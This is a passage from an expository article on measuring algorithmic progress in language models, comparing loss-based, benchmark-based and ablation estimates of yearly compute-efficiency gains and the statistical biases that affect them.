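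The last row shows why the formula keeps parameters and data separate. A formula that used only total compute would predict the same performance for a model with one parameter trained on 10^24 tokens as for one with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens. This version also gives an implausible halving time of one to five months.

Most other changes to the preferred formula hardly affected the estimated halving time. Estimating the irreducible error E, which the preferred formula sets to zero, gave 8.8 months. Allowing for differences in vocabulary gave 8.0 months, and allowing for similarities between models from the same paper gave 8.1 months.

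The estimate changed much more depending on how Ho and colleagues handled missing data about repeated training. Some developers train on the same text several times, so a model can see more tokens than its training set contains. When Ho and colleagues counted tokens seen and dropped about 90 models with an unknown number of passes, the median halving time fell to 3.5 months, or 10.8× a year. When they kept those models and assumed a single pass, it was 9.1 months, or about 2.5× a year. The intervals overlap, and Ho and colleagues regard the results as broadly consistent.

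They also checked the result against the fixed-threshold method. In the paper's first version, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, compared with 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. The conference version, published at NeurIPS later in 2024, gives 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for ALiBi, or efficiency gains of 2.0× and 1.7× a year. These figures aren't conclusive, because they rest on few models and depend on the chosen threshold, but they don't suggest that 3× a year is far too low.

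### How much came from compute

The extrapolated 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023 corresponds to a halving time of about 7.5 months. Experiments that retrain old designs have since suggested another explanation for a gain this large. Ho and colleagues base their figure of million-fold growth in physical compute on a doubling every six months. That rate gives 260,000-fold growth in nine years and million-fold growth in ten, so their figure is a generous rounding.

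On a logarithmic scale, 22,000 is 4.3 powers of ten and a million is 6, so compute accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms for 42%. With 260,000 in place of a million, the shares would be 56% and 44%.

A different calculation splits the improvement in predictions instead of the growth in effective compute. Suppose an old model and a new one differ in parameters, data and methods. Changing the parameters first and the methods last gives one division of the credit, and reversing the order gives another. A Shapley analysis, which comes from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. The conference version gives these shares for some pairs of models:

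| From | To | More parameters | More data | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 48% | 21% | 32% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 (2021) | 63% | 30% | 7% |

Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding. The share for better use of parameters is almost always zero. Overall, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement to more compute and data, and 5–40% to algorithms.

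Spending on compute rose sharply around 2018, which is enough to reduce the share for algorithms in later years even if algorithmic progress didn't slow. Ho and colleagues also estimated separate rates of algorithmic progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The later rate was higher every time, but only the split at 2017 showed a large difference, and they don't consider this strong evidence of an acceleration.

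### What the Transformer was worth

Ho and colleagues estimated the value of the Transformer by multiplying the predicted loss of every Transformer by a constant. In the first version of the paper, the design lowers loss by 4.6%. This is a large gain because, under the fitted exponents, reducing loss by other means takes a lot of compute. Doubling both parameters and data, which takes four times the compute, lowers the two error terms by only 4.6% and 2.7%.

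At a budget of 10^25 FLOP, the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain is 7.2×, with a 95% interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. A gain of 7.2× is 2.85 doublings, or 23 months at eight months per doubling, which is the basis for the claim that the Transformer was worth almost two years of progress. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues raise the estimate to 9.6×, with a 90% interval from 4.3× to 34.5×.

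Those intervals cover anything from one year of progress to nearly four. The constant is also the same at every date and for every Transformer, so it can't show whether the design helped more in some uses than in others. For example, Transformers are particularly good with long passages, but Ho and colleagues didn't control for the length of text each model could process at once.

The paper separately estimates the gain from one other advance, known as Chinchilla scaling. In 2022, Hoffmann and others found that developers had been building models with too many parameters and too little training text for their budgets. The first version of the paper estimates that correcting this gave a gain of between 1.75× and 4×, depending on model size. Epoch AI's summary of that version equates this to 8 to 16 months of progress. The conference version lowers the estimate to between 1.25× and 1.6×, which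 would be about three to five months at the same rate.

### One estimate, several intervals

The estimated halving time has stayed at about eight months, but the interval around it has changed a lot. The first version of the paper reported a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The conference abstract by Ho and colleagues reports a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI gives an efficiency gain of 3× a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5× to 64×.

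Most of this widening comes from a change in which estimate the paper used as its headline. Both versions include a narrow interval from the preferred formula alone and a wide one that pools several formulas. The first version used the narrow interval as its headline, and the conference version used the wide one.

| Estimate | Median halving time | Interval in months | As a yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
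| First version, preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 (95%) | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| First version, ten best fits pooled | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 (95%) | 2.9× (1.6× to 256×) |
| Conference version, preferred formula | 6.1 months | 3.3–11.3 (90%) | 3.9× (2.1× to 12×) |
| Conference version, many formulas pooled | 7.5 months | 1.7–22.5 | 3.0× (1.4× to 133×) |

The conference version labels its pooled interval as 95% in the results but as 90% in the abstract, so it's best not to rely on the exact percentage. The range in the 2026 essay is the same interval, expressed as yearly gains instead of halving times. A halving time of 2 months is a gain of 64× a year, and one of 22 months is 1.5×. Ho explains in notes to the essay that the interval is wider than in the original paper because the calculation used updated data.

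The preferred formula's estimate has also risen, from 2.7× to 3.9× a year in the conference version. A reader who trusts that formula would therefore quote nearly 4×. The "3×" figure is now the median across many formulas.

Ho and colleagues write that there is reason to be sceptical of the very short halving times, so an upper end of 64× doesn't make that rate a serious possibility. When the data barely determine β, some resampled fits give it a value close to zero, and dividing by it produces an enormous rate. The slow end of the range deserves more attention, because a gain of 1.5× a year would still look like steady progress.

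Part of the uncertainty arises because models from 2022 had both better methods and far more compute than those from 2014. If methods had improved and compute had grown at perfectly steady rates, no regression could separate their effects. The estimate depends on models that break this pattern, such as small models from later years and large ones from earlier years.

None of these intervals accounts for changes in how researchers test their models, and several such changes would make progress look too fast. Splitting words into smaller pieces lowered the perplexity of one otherwise unchanged LSTM by about 30%, equivalent to more than three years of progress at 10% a year. Cleaning the WikiText-103 text before the test can lower perplexity by about 10%. Ho and colleagues estimate that the yearly benefit from giving models longer passages of text could be 10–60% as large as the benefit from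 all algorithmic progress, though this could reasonably count as part of that progress. They expect most differences in testing to add noise, and think the total fall in perplexity is too large for changes in testing to explain.

### When compute goes with better methods

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year, but *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found differences of up to 61×. These differences would only add noise if they were unrelated to how much compute each developer used. But Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers choose their compute after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments, so compute and the quality of methods are probably related.

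The selection argument could change the study's estimates a lot. Whitfill also found an error in the study's code, but Ho reports in the Epoch AI essay that it didn't change the numbers very much.

The bias is easiest to see in a simplified formula in which loss depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the methods, q:

ln L = constant − c × (ln C + ln q)

Let g be the true efficiency gain per year and m the yearly growth factor of compute. Each model's methods and compute then consist of a trend and a deviation from it:

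ln q = t × ln g + (how far the methods are above or below that year's average)

ln C = t × ln m + (how far the compute is above or below that year's average)

Now suppose that the deviation in methods is r times the deviation in compute, plus noise. The methods term then becomes t × ln g + r × (ln C − t × ln m), and the whole formula becomes:

ln L = constant − c × [(1 + r) × ln C + (ln g − r × ln m) × t] + noise

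The regression sees only C and the date. It gives compute a coefficient of c × (1 + r) and gives time one of c × (ln g − r × ln m). Dividing the second by the first gives the estimated rate:

estimated ln g = (ln g − r × ln m) / (1 + r)

Whitfill proves the equivalent result for training set size, assuming unlimited parameters and zero irreducible error. The result requires r to be greater than −1, since otherwise extra compute would appear to make models worse.

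When r is positive, developers with more compute also have better methods, and the regression attributes part of the methods' effect to compute. Because compute grew throughout the period, the regression then attributes too little progress to the passage of time, and the estimated rate is too low. When r is negative, the regression underestimates the effect of compute, and the estimated rate is too high.

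For example, suppose the true gain is 3× a year and compute grows 4.1× a year, close to the doubling every six months that Ho and colleagues cite. The logarithms are 1.10 and 1.41. With r = +0.3, the regression gives (1.10 − 0.3 × 1.41) / 1.3 = 0.52, or about 1.7× a year. With r = −0.3, it gives (1.10 + 0.3 × 1.41) / 0.7 = 2.17, or about 8.8× a year. These values of r are invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

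The quantity r is the slope of the relationship between compute and methods, not a correlation coefficient. A value of +0.3 means that a developer with ten times its rivals' compute has methods 10^0.3, or about 2, times as good. The last column of the table reverses the calculation and gives the true rate that would produce an estimate of 3×.

| r | Quality of methods at ten times the compute | A true 3× appears as | An estimated 3× would really be |
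|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.5× | 8.8× | 1.4× |
| −0.1 | 0.8× | 4.0× | 2.3× |
| 0 | 1× | 3.0× | 3.0× |
| +0.1 | 1.3× | 2.4× | 3.9× |
| +0.3 | 2× | 1.7× | 6.4× |

A modest link between compute and methods is therefore enough to change the estimate from 1.4× to 6.4× a year. More data of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval but leave it centered on the wrong value.

Whitfill also ran a simulation that used the real models' dates and training-set sizes but invented differences in the quality of their methods. The true gain in data efficiency was set at 0.45 a year in natural log units, or 1.57×. The regression estimated 0.165 (1.18× a year) when quality and training-set size had a correlation of 0.5, and 0.93 (2.5× a year) when the correlation was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking these magnitudes too seriously, since they depend on how much the methods are assumed to differ.

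For a correlation of 0.5, putting these two results into the formula above gives r ≈ 0.25 and training sets that grow about 2.6× a year. A correlation of 0.5 in this simulation therefore has a somewhat smaller effect than the value of 0.3 in the illustration.

### Which way the real data lean

r could plausibly be positive or negative. Whitfill suggests that companies with the largest datasets may also have the best methods, because both depend on good data engineering. This would make r positive and the 3× figure too low. But a company with better methods might lead without a very large training run, and so have less reason to pay for one. This would make r negative and the 3× figure too high.

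The fitted exponents offer some evidence that r is negative. A negative r lowers the data exponent, β, because models with more data tend to have worse methods and so benefit less from the data than they otherwise would. Controlled experiments, which hold methods fixed, give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. Whitfill notes that dividing by 0.37 instead of 0.04 would make the estimated rate about nine times smaller, but calls this very much a first-pass argument.

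The factor of nine applies to the logarithm of the yearly gain, so it would turn 3× a year into 3^(1/9), or 1.13×, with a halving time of nearly six years. Ho mentions this possibility in the Epoch AI essay and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho acknowledges that the bias could be in either direction, but gives a number only for the case where true progress was slower.

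But selection bias can't plausibly account for the whole ninefold difference. The calculation replaces β and leaves b, the other fitted constant, unchanged, although the bias affects both under Whitfill's own formula. For selection alone to reduce β from 0.37 to 0.04, r would have to be −0.89. With training sets growing 2.6× a year and Ho and colleagues' estimate of 0.90 for progress in the use of data, the true rate would then be negative, with methods needing about twice as much data each year to reach the same loss. If true progress had been zero, r would be −0.49 and the true β about 0.08. Under these assumptions, selection can explain at most a roughly twofold difference in the exponent, unless methods got worse.

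Something else must explain the rest. Ho and colleagues point to the limited range of their data, since most of their models used amounts of compute at which scaling laws with very different exponents have similar slopes. Earlier experiments by Kaplan and others had found an exponent of only 0.048 for compute. The treatment of irreducible error may also matter. The experimental value of 0.37 describes how quickly loss approaches a floor. The preferred formula has no floor, so it needs a smaller exponent to fit a curve that is flattening out. Ho and colleagues doubt this explanation because adding a floor hardly changed their exponents. But the fitted floor for WikiText-103 was about zero, so the check gives little evidence about the effect of a realistic floor.

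The choice of tests is another reason to suspect a negative r. Many of the early and small models learned only from the training text in WikiText or Penn Treebank, which closely resembles the test text. Large general models learned mostly from other material, and GPT-2's training data left out Wikipedia. In a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3, including Wikipedia and other high-quality text without changing the training set's size lowered perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Among models from the same year, those with large training sets may therefore look less efficient on these tests than they were.

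Publication may have a similar effect, because a paper about a small model usually needs a clever method to be worth publishing, while a very large model can attract attention for its size alone. The small models in the data may therefore have unusually good methods for their year.

These points make an overestimate somewhat more likely than an underestimate for the models that Ho and colleagues studied. But the evidence is indirect, and nobody has estimated r from the data. The sign could also differ among recent commercial developers, where the companies with the largest budgets can hire many of the best researchers.

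Whitfill suggests removing the bias with experiments in which the researcher assigns the compute or the method, so that neither depends on the other. Published models could also work if something had changed developers' compute without affecting their methods. One example might be a chip shortage that affected only some companies, provided it didn't also push them to find more efficient methods.

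## Estimating the rate for models released since 2023

Loss on old collections of text is a poor measure of newer models. Post-training teaches a model to answer questions instead of continuing an article, so it can make the model far more useful without lowering that loss. Estimates for the years since 2023 therefore use benchmarks, which are standard tests with a score between 0% and 100%.

No single benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend. According to Epoch AI, before GPT-5 came out, models had nearly reached full marks on most of the benchmarks where GPT-3 scored above a trivial level. OpenAI's o3, for example, got 93% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Newer benchmarks are too hard to distinguish between older models. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much better.

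### Joining many benchmarks into one ability score

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind dealt with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. Their formula is:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function like the one Erdil and Besiroglu used for image recognition. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α differs between benchmarks and sets how quickly the score rises with ability.

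The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team used WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, as the reference and set its difficulty D to 0 and its slope α to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On a harder, hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, the same two models would score 6% and 61%.

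A least-squares fit finds the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Every model has scores on at least four benchmarks, and this overlap lets the fit compare models that share no benchmark. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the estimated abilities need not rise with either.

A single number can't fully describe a model's skills. For example, Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. But the predictions are good overall, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

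### From ability to a yearly saving

The next step relates ability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the ability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of:

g = e^(Δb/k)

Estimating k is difficult because compute and methods improved together. The team therefore looked at families of models trained by one developer with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

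The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. By this accounting, slightly more than half of the rise came from better methods and the rest from more compute. A different k would change that division, as the results for each family show.

| Family used for k | k | Δb per year | Yearly gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10×) |
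| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50×) |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. Compute accounts for less of the rise in ability, which leaves more to attribute to methods, and that larger amount is then divided by the smaller k. The team distrusts the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the estimate would be 4× to 5× a year. The paper gives the full range across families as 1× to 50×, while a later table from Epoch AI gives 2× to 50×.

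Other ways of analysing the same collection of models give quite different answers:

| Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from families, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| k from families, most efficient models | 9× | 3–40× |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| k from all models, most efficient models | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× |
| Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× |
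| Direct observation | 10× | 2–400× |

The "most efficient" models are those with the highest b when they came out, whether or not they were the most capable.

Estimating k from all models at once makes the rate too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting a simple line through all of them counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute. The two results near 3× are therefore weak support for the older figure.

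The regression includes the release date, which should help with the selection bias that Whitfill described, but that bias could still make its k too low and its rate too high. Its results imply a k of about 0.12, as low as the k for LLaMA 3.1.

Direct observation doesn't require k. The team took bands of ability 0.3 units wide and, in each, selected the first model and every later model that used less compute than any before it. They then fitted a line through the compute figures. Ten bands gave yearly savings between 2× and 400×, with a median of about 10×. The two highest results, 300× and 400×, come from overlapping bands, so they aren't independent evidence of a very high rate.

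Conversely, the team measured how much ability rose among models with about the same training compute. The median rise was 0.4 units a year. With a k of 0.168, this is equivalent to an 11-fold saving in compute each year, close to the result from the bands.

### The cheapest model at each score

The Rosetta Stone work uses direct observation as a side check, while *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses it as the main method. Aaron Scher published this analysis in December 2025 with the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

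For every fifth point on the index, Scher listed the models that scored at least that much. He kept each model that had used less training compute than any before it, then fitted a line through the logarithm of their compute. The main results leave out models with the least certain compute estimates.

| Score of at least | Models on the line | Period | Factor per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
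| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000× | 8 |
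| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 6× | 0 |

Scher chose the weights by judging how much each line should count. The weighted average slope is 1.76 powers of ten a year, or 57×, rounded to 60× in the title. The unweighted median slope is 1.21 powers of ten a year, or 16×. An unweighted average of the yearly factors, rather than the slopes, would be about 2,500×.

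Scher's overall estimate, which takes into account both figures and earlier research, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

As a check, he tested the trend on the two Alibaba models described earlier. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Allowing 10% extra for post-training, its training compute was 1.1 × 6 × 72×10^9 × 18×10^12, or 8.6×10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B used 7.8×10^23 FLOP, 11 times less. At 57× a year, an 11-fold reduction should take 7.1 months, close to the actual gap of about 7.5 months.

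But Scher chose both models partly because they were near the frontier of compute efficiency, so the check provides little evidence about ordinary models. The newer model also used about 60 million output tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. The extra tokens don't explain the whole saving, because the two models' base versions, before instruction or reasoning training, were also very close in ability.

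### How a few models produce absurd rates

At a score of 45, the fitted line covers less than seven months, during which the compute requirement fell by a factor of about 300. The rate of 30,000× per year comes from extending that slope to a full year.

The line starts with Grok 3, an xAI model that used a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same score with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. Scher acknowledges that methods didn't improve tenfold in that week. Without Grok 3, the slope is still about 3,300× a year. Removing the whole threshold lowers the weighted average from 57× to 25×, while the median stays at about 16×.

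GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that trend held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million. Scher leaves Grok 4 out of his main results because its compute estimate is too uncertain. When he includes all models with compute estimates, the rate at a score of 50 is 2.65×10^16 times a year, based on three models released within nine weeks.

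Short periods also magnify errors in the compute estimates. If the estimate for one of two models is wrong by a factor of two, the annual rate calculated from them is wrong by a factor of two when the models were released a year apart, and by a factor of 2^12, or about 4,000, when they were released a month apart.

Scher tested how much single models mattered by removing them one at a time and redrawing each line. At a score of 10, where the line has only three models, the rate ranged from 1.15× to 10 million× a year. At scores from 15 to 45, no single removal brought any rate below 7×. The conclusion that catch-up was faster than 3× a year therefore doesn't rest on one odd model, though the 60× figure is very sensitive to a few of them.

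Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, suspected that the results were mostly due to two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Both used a lot of compute for their ability, which makes later models look efficient. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44× and a median of 16×. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, but noted that removing just two models had lowered the weighted average from 57× to 44×, which he considered a large drop. He prefers the median because outliers affect it less.

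### Why the cheapest model gives a higher rate

A line through the models that used the least compute is also sensitive to errors that understate compute. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because a few models had wrong entries in Epoch AI's database. Errors that overstate compute affect the line much less, since the models with those errors rarely appear on it. Even without any progress, the lowest compute estimate would tend to fall as more models were added each year.

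Real differences between models have the same effect. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* analyzes the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its regression separates improvements that all developers shared from those specific to one developer or model. The shared gain was 7.5× over about 1.6 years, measured between the midpoints of the first and last periods, or about 3.5× a year.

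In the same data, the least compute any major developer needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold. When small developers are included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. If those reductions took about two years, the annual rates were roughly 7× and 90×.

The model that reaches a given level of performance with the least compute benefits from shared progress, its developer's private methods and anything that makes that particular model unusually efficient. Differences between individual models can be large. After allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile for efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile. Some of this gap may reflect specialisation or tuning for the test. A rate based on the models that used the least compute can therefore be accurate for the fall in minimum compute but much too high for typical progress.

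### Two estimates near the old figure

In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU. Ho uses the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate how much more compute the older approach would have needed to match the new score. The result is an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year.

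GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion parameters for every token. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token. Equal training compute therefore implies that gpt-oss-20b was trained on about 50 times as many tokens as GPT-3.

Over the five years between the models, 2× a year compounds to about 40× and 5× a year to about 4,000×, so the range is less precise than it looks. It is also based on only one pair of models and one benchmark. About half of the period came before 2023, so the rate since then could be higher than the average.

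Another estimate uses tasks instead of exam questions. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that the model completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the efficiency gain from two growth rates in natural logarithms:

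ln g = (growth of time horizon) / γ − (growth of training compute)

Here γ is the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1% increase in training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it at about 0.45 from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, so the larger models had more parameters but no more data. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by using the compute that would have given the same loss with the best balance of parameters and data.

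For example, if the time horizon doubles every seven months, its natural logarithm rises by 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62. If training compute grows fourfold a year, subtracting the logarithm of four leaves 1.23, which corresponds to an efficiency gain of 3.4× a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5×, with a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×. Epoch AI later rounded this to 3× in a table.

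This estimate includes gains from post-training, unlike the 3× that Ho and colleagues found for pretraining, so the similar numbers do not confirm the earlier result. The calculation also depends on two model families, and most of their time horizons are inferred from benchmark scores instead of measured.

### Objections to the catch-up rate

Shah agrees with Scher that 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress. But he thinks benchmark scores exaggerate the rate, mainly because developers increasingly train their models to score highly on well-known tests. Scher accepts this as an important limitation.

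Rosetta Stone tried to measure the effect by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results with ten on which they hadn't. Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. A difference this size could easily have arisen by chance. The test also can't detect training that raises scores on all benchmarks of a certain kind, whether or not developers report results on them.

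If this small bias of 0.12 units had built up over two years, correcting for it would lower Δb from 0.297 to 0.237 a year and the main estimate from 6× to 4×. Ho thinks benchmark-directed training should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models have also improved somewhat on other tasks.

Contamination, which happens when test questions or answers end up in the training data, also makes the estimated rate too high. It becomes more likely as a benchmark gets older, though Shah doubts it is a big factor.

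Shah objects that reasoning models achieve higher scores partly by using more compute each time they run, because they produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Counting only training compute leaves out this extra compute. Scher replies that reasoning training is algorithmic progress just as the Transformer was. He also argues that running costs matter little for dangerous uses, citing a study in which each successful cyberattack program cost about $24. Shah answers that running costs matter for the ordinary, economically useful tasks that models can do today.

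Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different quantities. Scher's rate is suitable for estimating how soon another developer could afford to train a model with a given ability. It overstates the fall in total cost, especially when the newer model needs many more tokens to do the same work.

Missing and uncertain compute estimates could bias the rate either way. OpenAI's o1, for example, reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute. Including it would remove Grok 3 from the start of the line and make the slope less steep. But other closed models might have matched old scores with very little compute, and leaving those out would make the rate too low. Shah usually expects missing models to bias the rate downward.

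Several other features of Scher's data probably make the rate too high. GPT-4 scored 21.5, but it is the first point on the lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 because the data contain no earlier models that reached those scores. The index also gives a lot of weight to recent kinds of tasks, such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained older models to do. The compute figures mostly leave out post-training. Scher believes post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for most of the models, but Grok 4 used far more.

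Scher and Shah both forecast the least compute needed to score 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. Scher predicted a 20-fold reduction from the estimated 3.8×10^24 FLOP of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and Shah predicted a 13-fold reduction. Shah added that this measure overstates what he would call catch-up progress, so they disagree mostly about how to interpret the number. Checking the forecasts requires scores on the same version of the index, but Scher expected its mix of tests to change.

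### Whether progress sped up after 2023

The jump from 3× to 16× or 60× a year does not by itself show that progress accelerated, because the newer estimates differ from the older one in ways that could each raise the measured rate even if methods had improved at a constant pace. The older estimate is based on loss, covers pretraining and follows the average model of each year. The newer ones are based on benchmark scores, include post-training and follow the most efficient model. They also include distilled models, which the older study left out.

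There is some separate evidence of a real acceleration. The Rosetta Stone paper found that the ability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. This is just short of the doubling that its method counts as an acceleration, and the method also detected accelerations in 38% of simulations that contained none. But METR's time horizons suggest a similar change in 2024, when their doubling time fell from about seven months to four.

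A modest acceleration in ability can imply a much larger acceleration in efficiency. If growing compute contributed 0.25 units of ability a year throughout, then better methods contributed 0.10 units a year before April 2024 and 0.44 afterwards. When k is 0.168, those contributions correspond to efficiency gains of 1.8× and about 14× a year. In the time-horizon example above, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four raises the efficiency gain from 3.4× to 24× a year.

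These calculations assume that training compute kept growing at the same rate and that its effect on ability didn't change. They also credit better methods with any improvement from uncounted post-training or from longer reasoning before each answer. An acceleration is plausible, but these figures can't establish its size.

Ho also thinks progress may have sped up as post-training became more important. His best guess in the Epoch AI essay is about 10× a year for all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He calls the evidence shoddy and says his estimate might change from day to day.

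As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, includes no newer yearly estimate. That month, Epoch AI changed the statistical model behind its Capabilities Index, the continuously updated version of the Rosetta Stone scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. This should make the ability scores easier to interpret, but most of the uncertainty in the 6× estimate comes from k. Reducing that uncertainty would take more families of models trained with the same methods at different sizes.

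## Retraining old designs at several scales

In published models, the developer, the data and the budget usually change along with the methods, so it's hard to say how much of a newer model's advantage comes from its methods. An experimenter can hold the other things fixed. The usual way is to take a good modern model, put back one old component and measure how much more compute the altered model needs. This is called an ablation, and it has four steps:

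1. Train the modern model and record how its loss falls as it uses more compute.
2. Replace one component with its predecessor, retune the learning rate and train again on the same data.
3. Choose a loss that both models reach.
4. Divide the compute the altered model needed by the compute the modern model needed.

This is the kind of experiment that Whitfill suggested for avoiding selection bias. But retraining is expensive, which keeps the experiments small.

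Hans Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The totals in the paper's newest version, from November 2026, differ from those in earlier versions and in posts that cite them. The figures below come from the newest version unless otherwise noted.

### One component at a time

The ablations used a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues compared the models at a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all the altered models could reach. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of 200, so these models were very poor at predicting text.

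| Change | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation moved from after each block to before it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
| SGD replaced by AdamW | Decides how to update the parameters | 1.67× |
| Sinusoidal position encoding replaced by rotary | Marks where each token stands in the text | 1.44× |
| GeLU replaced by SwiGLU | Transforms the signals inside each layer | 1.17× |
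| Layer normalisation replaced by RMSNorm | A simpler way to normalise | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set how fast training slows down | under 1.05× |

Each of these changes gives a gain of less than 2×. Some of the figures also depend on the settings. For example, researchers once thought the gap between SGD and AdamW was much larger, but it shrinks with small batches and a suitable momentum setting. The benefit of rotary encoding probably depends on passage length, which was only 128 tokens here.

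### Why the gains don't simply multiply

If the gains were independent, multiplying them would give the combined gain from all the changes. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer that resembles the original 2017 design and combines the old activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The product of the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was measured to be 1.33 times as efficient.

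They made the same comparison with an LSTM, the older type of network that the Transformer replaced. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, but multiplying the separate gains gives a prediction of 21.7×. Most of this gap is the same discrepancy as before, because the prediction includes the predicted 3.55× for the four newer components. Replacing that with 1.33× lowers it to 8.1×.

Ablations can exaggerate efficiency gains. Suppose two new components halve the compute needed when used together but do nothing separately. Removing either one doubles the compute, so each appears to be worth 2× and the pair 4×, when the pair is really worth 2×. Adding each one alone to the old design would understate the gain, because neither would seem to help.

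But the size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes. A note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 2.7× when the comparison uses individual training runs, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55×. With that method, the gain over the LSTM is 5.9× instead of 7.9×.

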